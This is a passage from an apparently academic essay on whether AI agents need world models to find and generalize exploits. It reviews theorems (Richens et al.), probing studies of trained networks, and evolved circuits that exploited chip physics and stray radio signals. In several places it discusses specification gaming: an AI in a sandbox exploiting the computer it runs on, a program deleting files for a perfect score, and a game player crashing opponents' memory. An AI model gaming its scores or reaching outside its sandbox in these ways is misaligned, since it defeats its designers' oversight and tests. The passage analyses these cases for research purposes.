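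The reply goes too far if it is meant as a strict limit, though, because a trick that works in 20 settings thanks to a feature they share will also work in a twenty-first setting with that feature, whether or not the designers thought to include that setting. The reply is right that success in the 20 settings doesn't guarantee success in the next one.

Which exploits survive training also depends on what the designers vary. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune could remove the eat-and-refuse habit by shuffling the food and poison because they controlled the order. Feldt could have varied the weight and speed of his simulated aircraft, but the braking software would presumably still have triggered the overflow, because every run stored its numbers in the same way. In Armstrong's room the designers could change the patient, the cancer and the tools between runs while the computer and the scoring program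 stayed the same. Training would then tend to remove the exploits that depend on one patient and keep those that depend on the machine. Varying only what is inside a sandbox may thus leave the system with exploits that rely on what is outside it, and these would work in any new simulation on the same kind of machine. To prevent this, the designers would have to vary the machine too, as engineers have done when evolving circuits to work on different chips.

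### Selection that keeps running

A fixed trick eventually fails on some target. If training is still running, the trick can then change without any agent working out how to change it. Suppose the cuckoo's hosts began to build deeper nests, so that a chick's usual push no longer got the eggs out. Chicks that happened to push a little higher would get more food and leave more descendants, and after some generations most cuckoos would push higher, even if no chick ever noticed the problem. Dennett calls the reasons behind such behaviour free-floating rationales, because neither the animal nor the process that shaped it represents them.

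Exploits can spread this way even if no agent survives a failure, because only the selection process has to survive, as in the evolution of a fear of heights. The objection from the narrow view, that someone must survive the failures, is clearly right for a single agent with a single attempt. But suppose one step of the six-step exploit has changed, and 50 copies of the agent each try a random one-step variation once. If each has a 1 in 54 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 61%. The training process can then strengthen whatever that copy did, and the other copies will do it too.

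Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on whether one failure makes the remaining attempts less likely to work. After a failed prison escape, the guards search every cell, so 50 prisoners who each try something different are not much better off than one. But 50 attempts on computers whose owners never talk to each other are nearly independent. Selection can thus adapt an exploit when there are many separate targets, but mostly not when there is a single alert opponent.

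The training process must also keep receiving scores from the place where the exploit is supposed to work. Developers often stop training a system before they release it, and selection then can't adapt it further until training resumes. But a system that keeps learning from its users may come to shift their behaviour without having any model of them.

### A habit of trying things

Selection can also take place inside a single agent. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* describes the psychologist David Rosenbaum's proposal that intelligent action comes from neural systems in the brain competing and cooperating with nobody in charge. An artificial agent could use a much simpler form of selection, varying its behaviour and keeping whatever raises the score. Because this habit is itself a policy, training could reinforce it in one environment, and the agent could then use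 it in another to find new exploits rather than repeat a memorized one.

With these tools the burglar could open all 1,000 doors, including the 700 of other makes, if each lock clicks when a cut is right. As in the six-step exploit, the habit is practically useless without such a signal. An agent with this habit also needs a memory that lasts through the trial, a score it can observe while acting, and failures that don't end the attempt.

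Defenders of the narrow view reply that such an agent has a small model. After three clicks, the agent has a record of three depths that work, and one can use this record to predict what will happen if it cuts them again. The record fits the definition of a world model, although it covers very little. However, the agent acquires it by exploiting the lock, and starts with no information about that particular lock. So the agent does end up with a model, but this doesn't show that it needed one to begin.

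The habit works only if a lock stays the same between tries and changing the fourth cut doesn't undo the first three. An observer could infer both facts from the habit's success, so on the loosest reading of the word, the habit contains a model. But the agent has no internal variable that tracks either fact, and it would go on filing keys even if the lock reset itself after every try.

Dennett gives the related example of Alan Turing, who showed that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Such a machine can add numbers it has never been given before. But Dennett also thinks that the more a machine can do, the less convincing it is to say that it comprehends nothing, and he expects partial comprehension to come in many degrees. These degrees matter for the habit of trying things. A burglar who files at random until he hears a click predicts nothing about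 the next lock. But if he has noticed that locks with a lion on them usually need a deep first cut, and starts with a deep cut on a lion lock he has never seen, he is predicting the result of an action he hasn't yet tried on that lock.

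## The case that wide generalization always brings a model with it

On the third view, an agent without a model is limited, but few highly capable agents lack one. Any system that does well across enough goals or conditions must have learned how its environment responds to its actions, even if its designers used model-free training. The burglar who starts with a deep cut on lion locks has begun to learn such a model. Someone who could open any lock in town, jam it, or make it look untouched would need to know much more about locks.

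Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an early attempt to prove something like this in 1970. Their "good regulator theorem" is famous for concluding that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) argues that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, so it always does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this policy as a model, but the policy could be to take the same action in every state. A heater that is always on might keep a house at a steady temperature through an unchanging winter, but nobody could learn from its policy what would happen with the heater off. By Conant and Ashby's standard, a program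 that opened every game with the same distant move would also have a model.

Richens and colleagues assume more about the agent and reach a stronger conclusion. They show that an agent that can achieve many different goals must contain enough information to predict what its actions will do.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, or $P$ for short. The agent sees the full state, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate $\hat{P}$ of these probabilities with bounded error.

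A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The number of sub-goals, $n$, is the goal's depth. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is hard, the robot should look for the engineer, so a competent robot's choice is evidence of how likely each option is to work.

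Richens and colleagues measure an agent's competence by comparing it with the best possible agent, regardless of how it was designed or trained. An agent with failure rate $\delta$ achieves every goal of depth up to $n$ with at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable probability. If the best possible robot would achieve such a goal half the time, a robot with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

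An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes, and an agent must push it ten times, closing it again whenever it opens. The agent can bet that the door will open at most $r$ times or that it will open more than $r$ times, and its first action commits it to one of these bets. When $r = 2$, the first bet wins with probability 0.38 and the second with probability 0.62, so the best agent takes the second. When $r = 3$, the first bet's probability rises to 0.65, so the best agent switches to it. An observer who finds the switch at $r = 3$ can conclude, without seeing the door, that it opens on roughly 26% to 35% of pushes. More pushes narrow the range.

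An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point. The wrong bet at $r = 2$ has 62% of the best achievable chance of winning. A failure rate of 0.1 rules out that mistake, but a failure rate of 0.4 doesn't, so the observer learns less from the second agent. By offering such bets for every state, action and outcome, the observer can estimate all the probabilities in the environment, with errors no larger than

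$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The agent needs a more accurate model if it fails less often or can achieve longer goals. Longer goals can offset a higher failure rate, and vice versa. An agent that fails at 90% of what is achievable, on goals of up to 442 sub-goals, has the same bound on its model's error as one that fails at 10%, on goals of up to 50.

### Rare events

The table shows what the bound allows for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1. The last column gives the depth at which the largest possible error is no bigger than the probability itself.

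| True probability | Largest error, 50 sub-goals | Largest error, 1,000 sub-goals | Sub-goals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.106 | 0.024 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.014 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.0047 | 221 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 0.0015 | 2,221 |

With 50 sub-goals, the agent must know quite well how a fair coin behaves. But for an event with a probability of 0.01, the largest error is about 0.021, over twice the true value. The agent could treat the event as impossible, or as three times as likely as it is, and still meet the theorem's conditions. For a one-in-a-million event, the value in the last column would be about 2.2 million. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent may not have to learn some improbable transitions.

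This matters for exploits that depend on rare accidents, such as the random bit flips in Armstrong's follow-up, but less for exploits that work every time. In Feldt's landing simulator, a large enough force always made the stored number roll over to zero. The bound is zero when $P = 1$, so an agent that met the theorem's conditions in such an environment would have to model the overflow, provided the stored number was part of the state it observed. An exploit can be hard to find because few actions trigger it, even if those actions trigger it every time.

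### Agents that escape the theorem

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents don't need a world model if their goals all concern the very next state. To pursue such goals perfectly, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to bring about the state it wants. That action is the best choice whether it works 90% of the time or 20%, as long as the alternatives are worse. An observer therefore can't even roughly estimate the probabilities from the agent's choices.

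Some of the simplest exploits require no more than this. The program that deleted the target files needed only one destructive act to get its perfect score. The theorem also doesn't apply to a system with only one goal, since an observer can't offer bets to a network that takes a board position and returns a move. So the five-in-a-row player could have lacked a model without contradicting the theorem.

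If an agent is good at many long goals but fails completely at a few, its failure rate is, strictly speaking, 1, and the bound becomes useless. To test such agents in practice, Richens and colleagues built a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Agents trained on longer records could achieve longer goals. All of them failed completely at some goals, yet the probabilities recovered from their choices were accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, much as the theorem would predict for agents without such failures.

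Nayebi (2026) later proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that if an agent does well on average over a suitable family of bets, an observer can recover the probabilities with a small average error, even if the agent sometimes chooses at random. The error for one particular action can still be large, and that may be the action an exploit needs.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, go further in this direction. They prove that an agent that looks only at the current state and isn't optimal can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of 1 for goals of every depth. They therefore study one transition at a time. If an agent does well on bets about a particular transition, its model of that transition must be accurate to within

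$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this bound is about 0.044 when $P = 0.5$, less than half of the earlier bound. For an event with a probability of 0.01, it is about 0.013, which is still larger than the probability itself. Lu and colleagues point out that an agent often succeeds with a completely wrong model of parts of the world that don't affect its success. Their main testing procedure also requires knowing the true probability to compare with the agent's choices. Engineers could use it to check whether an agent understands a mechanism they already understand, but not to discover that it has learned about a flaw they have overlooked.

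Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues emphasize that they prove only that the information exists in the policy. An observer extracts the probabilities by giving the agent many different goals. This resembles the loosest reading of "representation", on which a model is whatever someone could recover from behaviour. But the recovered information predicts the results of different actions, which is much more than a single winning move would reveal, and it meets the definition of a world model. The theorem does not settle whether the agent can use this information to find a new exploit.

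### When the environment changes

An agent can be good at many goals in one environment and still fail when the environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, had already studied agents that adapt to changes. In their setting, the agent makes one decision, and its success depends on that decision and on other variables. Someone can alter those variables, for instance by fixing one at a certain value, moving an object, or hiding one of the agent's inputs. If the agent makes the best possible decision after every such alteration and every random mixture of them, an observer can recover a complete causal model of the variables that affect its success. If the agent falls slightly short, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

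A causal model contains more information than the world model in the 2025 theorem. Suppose a computer's temperature and the noise of its fan are both part of the state. To achieve goals on this computer, an agent has to predict how the two will change after each action. It doesn't have to know whether the heat makes the fan run or the fan makes the heat, unless someone replaces the fan with a silent one. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

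An agent that keeps choosing well through every change in the relevant conditions has a causal model of those conditions. This result is the best support the theorems give for the narrow view's claim that an exploit without a model will break. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

The assumptions are demanding, though. The agent knows which alteration has taken place, whereas a burglar usually has to find out that someone has changed the locks by failing to open one. Its decision also can't influence the environment on the way to success. That is fine for classifying pictures, but an exploit typically works by changing something, such as the contents of an opponent's memory. (Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, mention that Ceriscioli and Mohan removed the second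 restriction in 2025, for sequences of decisions.)

The theorem also concerns adapting to *every* change of the specified kind. The key that opened 300 doors worked under many changes of street, owner and door without any model, because none of these changes affected the lock.

### An influence the agent cannot see

An outside dependency usually breaks the assumptions of the 2025 theorem. The five-in-a-row network had no access to its opponents' memory, so it didn't observe the full state. If a computer's temperature drifts, the probabilities in a simulation that depends on it drift too. If an action crashes the computer permanently, the agent can't return to its earlier state.

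One could try to rescue the theorem by including only the game in the state, and nothing outside it. Say the player meets a randomly chosen opponent in each game, and 80% of opponents crash after a distant move. Within the game, the distant move wins with a probability of 0.8. A player that could achieve enough different goals in this game would have to know that number, at least approximately, so it would have a model of how the outside affects the game. But it wouldn't need a model of the outside itself. It wouldn't have to know anything about computer memory, and it couldn't predict that the number would drop to 0.1 after most programmers had fixed their code.

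Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may choose at random. For random choices, the failure rate has to be below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin between the two bets, which always gives it at least half of the best achievable chance, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error is at most

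$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{n}\,L} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts at the transition, and the goals have a depth of $2n+1$. For 50 attempts and $\delta = 0.1$, the largest error is about 0.12 when $P = 0.5$ and about 0.05 when $P = 0.01$.

The same bound holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. A blindfolded agent can bet on how often a door opens because the bet concerns the door's true state, which somebody else can check. After choosing a bet, the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, and Cifuentes notes that it may win without realizing it. The agent never has to see the door open, but to choose the right bet it must already have information about the door.

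Formally, the extension also covers outside dependencies, because the opponents' memory can be part of the state but hidden from the player. But it then applies only to a player that is good at goals about the memory, such as betting on how often it fills up. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concern only its observations may not need to know the underlying probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent, the best behaviour doesn't depend on those probabilities. Armstrong's AI has only a sandboxed goal, so the extension gives no reason to think it would model the computer its room runs on.

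Cifuentes also gives a simpler set of bets that shows how hard it is to test for rare events. The agent bets on either one success or a run of failures. If the probability of success is 0.01, the run of failures is the better bet up to a length of 458, and an observer can work out the probability from where the agent switches. If the longest run on offer is 50, the agent never switches, and the observer learns only that the probability is below about 0.056.

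Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, treat hidden states differently. They assume the environment can return to an earlier situation, as a simulator can, which allows repeated tests. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model of what it will observe after its actions, which is again an internal model of their effects.

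Nayebi explains that when states are hidden, different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on all bets up to a given depth. He also constructs pairs of environments in which the best bet is always the same although the probabilities differ. An agent that bets on the more likely outcome behaves the same way whether its chance of winning is 60% or 90%. An observer can find the difference by also offering lotteries with various chances of winning, since an agent that knows its chance is 60% will prefer a lottery with a 70% chance to the original bet. But no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent keeps track of a distinction its goals never test.

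If the goals do test a hidden distinction, the agent has to track it. Yamin and colleagues consider an agent that may find itself in one of two environments and has to work out which from experience. At some point it reaches a state that looks the same in both but requires different actions. They prove that if the agent does well enough in both environments, its memory at that point must differ between them. If the agent always reaches the state and future rewards count almost as much as present ones, the distance between the two distributions of memory states is at least about

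$$1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result and $\Delta$ is what it loses by taking the wrong action. A distance of 0 would mean that the memory contains no information about the environment, and a distance of 1 that it identifies the environment perfectly.

Suppose that in five-in-a-row, opponents with fragile memories take slightly longer over their early moves, and the player can measure this. A distant move raises the player's chance of winning by 50 percentage points against these opponents and lowers it by 50 points against the others. If the player comes within 5 points of the best possible result against each kind, the distance between its memory states in the two cases is at least 0.8. If the two kinds are equally common, someone who saw only the player's memory could then tell which kind it was facing at least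 90% of the time.

The player would therefore have an internal variable that tracks a fact about the outside world, although nobody gave it an input for that fact. The variable could be as crude as "slow opponent, play far away", without any information about why slow opponents lose. Yamin and colleagues can recover the effects of actions from the memory only if the memory also contains enough information to predict the results of additional test goals. But the more finely an exploit has to adjust to hidden conditions, the more information about them the agent must carry.

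### Inside trained networks

The theorems establish what a sufficiently capable agent must contain. Researchers have also examined particular networks to see whether they learned a model in training. Zhu gives one reason to expect that they would. A network that learns to predict whole records of actions and observations learns both which action comes next, as a policy does, and what follows an action, as a world model does.

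Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next move in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The model received only lists of moves, without the rules or any view of the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, it predicted an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained probes, which are small networks that predict a particular fact from another network's internal state, to classify each square as empty, black or white. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

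A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. So Li's team changed the network's internal state until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network can't have memorized.

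Richens and colleagues raise two concerns about evidence of this kind. The first is that a probe is itself a trained network, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the original network or in the probe. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg reduced this concern for Othello in 2023 by showing that a much simpler, linear probe works well if it distinguishes "mine" from "theirs" instead of black from white. The second concern is that showing a network represents the current board doesn't show that it represents how actions change the board. The Othello network was also trained only to predict moves, not to win.

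*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues (2025), reports the experiment most directly relevant to model-free training. They examined an agent that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's designers built no model into it and trained it only to earn reward, though its network can process each position several times before it moves.

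Bush's team trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The probes succeeded, so the agent's internal state contained information about moves still far in the future. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the plan they read from its internal state became more accurate, as though the agent was using the time to think. When they wrote a different route into the internal state, the agent often followed it. During training, the agent began to form these plans at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra thinking time.

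This is good evidence that a system can have a model even if its training was model-free. But the conditions were nearly ideal for a model to form. Sokoban is a small, fully visible world with fixed rules, and the levels varied so much that memorized routes would have been of little use.

Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues (2024) reported a very different result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always produced a valid route between a new start and destination. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a network's routes, it contained many streets that don't exist, some of them running across other streets in physically impossible ways.

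Another test measured whether the networks kept track of location. Two different routes to the same intersection should leave a driver with the same options for the rest of the journey, but the networks often treated them differently. The defect had little effect on ordinary rides, but it mattered when detours forced a network off its chosen route. With detours at only 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds for a network trained on shortest routes. A network trained on random drives through the city coped much better because its training data included many turns that a sensible route would not, which made detours less unfamiliar.

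Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues found a similar problem with physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Their network learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately. But after some further training to predict the forces on the planets, the law that best described its answers wasn't Newton's, and that law differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

The taxi study is consistent with the theorems, because producing routes when there are no detours is far from achieving every goal up to some depth. The theorems imply that an agent without an accurate map must fail at some multi-step goals in the city, and detours exposed such failures. But the study does undermine the inference that impressive performance requires a model. A system can be nearly perfect on a large and varied set of ordinary tasks and still depend on habits that fail when conditions change slightly.

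The narrow view is therefore right that an agent without a model can't be good at everything and is likely to have trouble when conditions change. But model-free training doesn't guarantee that an agent has no model, so the narrow view should reassure designers much less. Richens and colleagues add that their proof requires competence only at a small set of simple either-or goals. An agent that learns to achieve those has, in principle, the information to plan for any other goal in the same environment. Training on tasks that look harmless could thus produce a model that is also useful for exploits.

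So repeated training on many patients and goals could well give the AI in Armstrong's example a model of the room. It would model the computer only if its performance depended on telling the computer's different states apart, or if it had learned about computers some other way, as language models do from text.

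## Evolved circuits that used signals nobody gave them

A large network can contain a model that nobody has looked for, so it is hard to be sure that an exploit works without one. Evolved electronic circuits avoid this problem because a few dozen logic cells plainly hold no model of the laboratory around them. If selection makes such a circuit depend on the laboratory, the dependence can't have required a model. Researchers can test for this dependence by heating the circuit, moving it or unplugging nearby equipment, and measuring how well it still works.

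### A circuit without a clock

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure a real chip. A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that stores each candidate as a string and produces new candidates by recombining and mutating the strings. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on settings in memory. Each string contained the 1,800 bits that configured a 10 by 10 corner of the grid.

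The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, because the circuit could count ticks during each wave. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip that could measure time. A single cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one wave of the 1 kHz tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

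To score a candidate, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst. If $i_t$ is the total for burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of bursts at 1 and 10 kHz, the score was proportional to

$$\Big|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\Big|$$

Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ to block an exploit. The measuring equipment gave slightly different readings for the two tones, by about 0.7% judging from the constants. With both constants set to 1, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a small score, and the search got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero.

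The population had 50 members and evolved for 5,000 generations. The best of the first random circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 650, the output clearly differed between the tones, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The search could test at most 250,000 of about $10^{542}$ possible configurations, so it depended on a score that rewarded tiny improvements. Earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, failed. The six-step exploit showed the same difference between getting a signal after each step and learning the result only at the end.

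To find the cells that mattered, Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as possible at constant values without harming performance. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of them had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these cells severely disrupted the circuit, even though the value it computed wasn't sent anywhere. Thompson suspected that neighbouring cells were influencing each other through the power supply or electromagnetically.

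A designer working from the wiring diagram would have removed these cells as useless. The diagram is a model of the chip, but it leaves out the influence the circuit exploited, much as the rules of five-in-a-row leave out the opponents' memory. Gordon and Bentley's survey *On Evolvable Hardware* mentions that some of the circuit's mechanisms remained unexplained even after months of analysis, so the people who ran the experiment didn't have a full model of the exploit either.

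### What happened when conditions changed

The finished circuit handled tones well away from the two used in training. Its output stayed at 5 volts for every frequency tested from 4.5 kHz up and at 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz.

Temperature was more of a problem. During evolution, the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of about 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At each of these temperatures, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong value for a small fraction of the time. The circuit could measure time only through the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

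When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the old region, the circuit that had been best again did worse, but another member worked perfectly. These results are milder than the popular version of the story, in which the circuit failed anywhere but on the exact piece of silicon where it had evolved. Gordon and Bentley come close to that version when they describe the design as not portable, even to a different area of the same chip.

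At five seconds per test, 100 generations take about 7 hours, compared with about 12 days for the original 4,100. The narrow view is right that the move damaged the best circuit, and a 7% loss could easily make a circuit useless as a product. But most of what the search had found must have carried over, or the repair would have taken much longer. The population also contained a nearly perfect replacement before any further evolution, but finding it requires keeping the other 49 circuits and testing them after the move.

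Two regions of one chip are probably more alike than two separate chips. Thompson's circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same type. A more recent experiment supports the popular story better. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved a circuit on a modern chip for 100 generations to produce pulses at a set frequency. When they loaded it onto three other chips of the same model, it produced no measurable output on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third.

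Heating the original chip to about 62°C raised the circuit's frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, but the circuit recovered when it cooled. This circuit was less stable to begin with, since its frequency varied by up to 100 Hz even in its original setting. Whitley and colleagues also measured how much the chips themselves differ. A simple oscillator they designed by hand ran at 9.4 to 9.9 MHz on four supposedly identical chips, a spread of about 6%.

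### The evolved radio

Thompson's circuit mostly exploited the chip it was made of. In an experiment that Bird and Layzell (2002) describe in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, some circuits used a signal from across the room. Layzell was trying to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate a regular wave, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The target frequency was 25 kHz. The fitness function was

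$$\text{fitness}=\begin{cases} a+k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}}-|f_{\text{target}}-f|\big) & \text{if } f>60\text{ Hz}\\[2mm] a & \text{if } f\le 60\text{ Hz}\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency over 20 readings, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of those readings, and $k$ is a constant. A steady 25 kHz wave gets all the points for frequency, while one that averages 25 kHz but ranges from 20 to 30 kHz gets two thirds of them.

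The term $a$ rewards any strong output, including noise. Layzell added it because random transistor networks almost never oscillate, so a score that depended on oscillation gave the search nothing to start from. Layzell had anticipated one outside signal, hum from the 50 Hz electricity supply, and the 60 Hz cutoff ensured that it didn't count as oscillation.

Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Their outputs were weak, and the frequencies fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough to score well during the 2 milliseconds of measurement.

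The circuits had not been given the aerial that a radio needs, so they used the copper tracks of the circuit board as one. The tracks were connected to an open switch that let almost no current through, which made the circuits extremely sensitive. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close, and fell again if that person was earthed.

In similar earlier research, the circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) satisfied the fitness function through a different exploit, aliasing, in which a fast wave looks like a slow one because the equipment samples it too rarely. For example, a 9 kHz wave sampled 10,000 times a second is indistinguishable from a 1 kHz wave. Layzell's equipment measured frequency in a way that prevented this, but the search still found the radio signals. No part of the search had to represent computers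 or radio waves, because circuits that happened to pick up the signals scored higher and the algorithm bred from them.

The radio contains nothing from which anyone could predict the effects of different actions, so it has no world model in the sense that matters for finding new exploits. If someone had switched the computers off, the circuit would presumably have lost its signal and had no way to replace it. The radio's output may still qualify as an internal variable that tracks something outside, since it varies with the computers' emissions and determines the radio's score. Bird and Layzell call the radio a novel sensor and write of its "knowledge of" the world.

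Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that built its own sensors in this way. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask put electrodes into a dish of iron salt solution, where metal threads grew along the strongest current. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which allowed more growth. After about half a day of training, the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. Pask had not specified a sensor for sound. The threads happened to be sensitive to vibration, and the reward preserved the arrangements in which this helped.

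### An oscilloscope and a soldering iron

Some of Layzell's other circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. He suspected that a tiny current was flowing through it to ground. When he tested this in a simulation, with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, the circuit worked. The oscilloscope had been present throughout the circuits' evolution, so selection did not favour circuits that could work without it.

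Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains. They did not need the iron to run, since they started again when the computer reloaded the configuration, whether the iron was on or off. The sudden disturbance in the power supply had apparently knocked them out of a fragile state. They also failed if the computer set the switches in a different order while loading, which suggests that they needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge.

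Even in the successful oscillators, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Bird and Layzell accept that circuits which exploit very particular conditions don't always generalize well. They compare such circuits to organisms in stable environments, which can survive with narrow specializations, and cite the biologist Michael Conrad's claim that general solutions are found only in organisms from highly variable environments. The comparison fits their results, but they did not vary the laboratory conditions to test whether more general circuits would evolve.

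### Circuits evolved on several chips at once

Thompson proposed such a test in his 1996 paper. He wanted to score every candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit could then score well only by working under all of these conditions. He thought success was likely but not certain.

In a smaller first attempt, described in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, Thompson (1998) took a population of circuits that had already evolved to distinguish the two tones and let it evolve further on five chips. He kept the chips at the limits of a range of conditions, including temperature, power supply and the circuit's position on the chip. Gordon and Bentley report that some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

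Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, then evolved a tone discriminator on four chips simultaneously. Silva and Floriano (2009), in lecture slides titled *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, describe the method. There was only one current design at a time. The algorithm made three random changes to it and undid them if the result scored worse. If $E_c$ is the score on chip $c$, with a penalty for output that flickers during a tone, the overall score was

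$$F=\min_{c=1,\dots,4} E_c$$

Because the algorithm scores each design by its minimum across the chips instead of its average, a trick that fails on even one chip adds little to the score. Suppose one design scores 100 on three chips and 20 on the fourth, while another scores 70 on all four. The first has the higher average, 80 against 70, but the algorithm prefers the second, whose worst score is 70 rather than 20.

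According to Silva and Floriano, the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature. They don't give the temperature range, and neither they nor Gordon and Bentley mention testing the circuit on a chip that wasn't used to evolve it. That would have been the most direct test of whether variety alone had produced a general solution.

There is good indirect evidence, though, that the design should work on most other chips of the same type. Gordon and Bentley report that it behaved exactly the same in a digital simulation as on the real chips. Such a simulation treats every cell as an ideal logic gate and leaves out the stray physical effects that distinguish one chip from another. Layzell's earlier oscillators had failed in simulation, even when it included the stray capacitance he expected. The new circuit worked in simulation, so it probably didn't rely on anything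 peculiar to the four chips.

Besides adding variety, Thompson and Layzell gave the circuit a 6 MHz clock signal, which the 1996 circuit didn't have. The new circuit didn't have to use the clock, but it did. The clock ticks 6,000 times during one wave of the slower tone and 600 times during one wave of the faster tone, so it provides a way to measure time that hardly depends on the chip. Testing on several chips favored circuits that used the clock over circuits that relied on quirks of the silicon, but this was possible only because the experimenters had supplied a clock. The circuit still depended on that outside signal. If the clock ran at half speed, a circuit that simply counted ticks would presumably respond to tones of half the frequency.

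The more physical quirks a search can exploit, the more training chips it needs, because even if any one quirk is unlikely to be on every training chip, some quirk may well be when there are many. Suppose a circuit could exploit any of 1,000 quirks, each present in a random half of all chips. A single training chip would have about 500 of them. Four training chips would have about 62 in common, and a circuit that relied on one of these would pass every test and then fail on half of all new chips. Ten training chips would have only about one in common.

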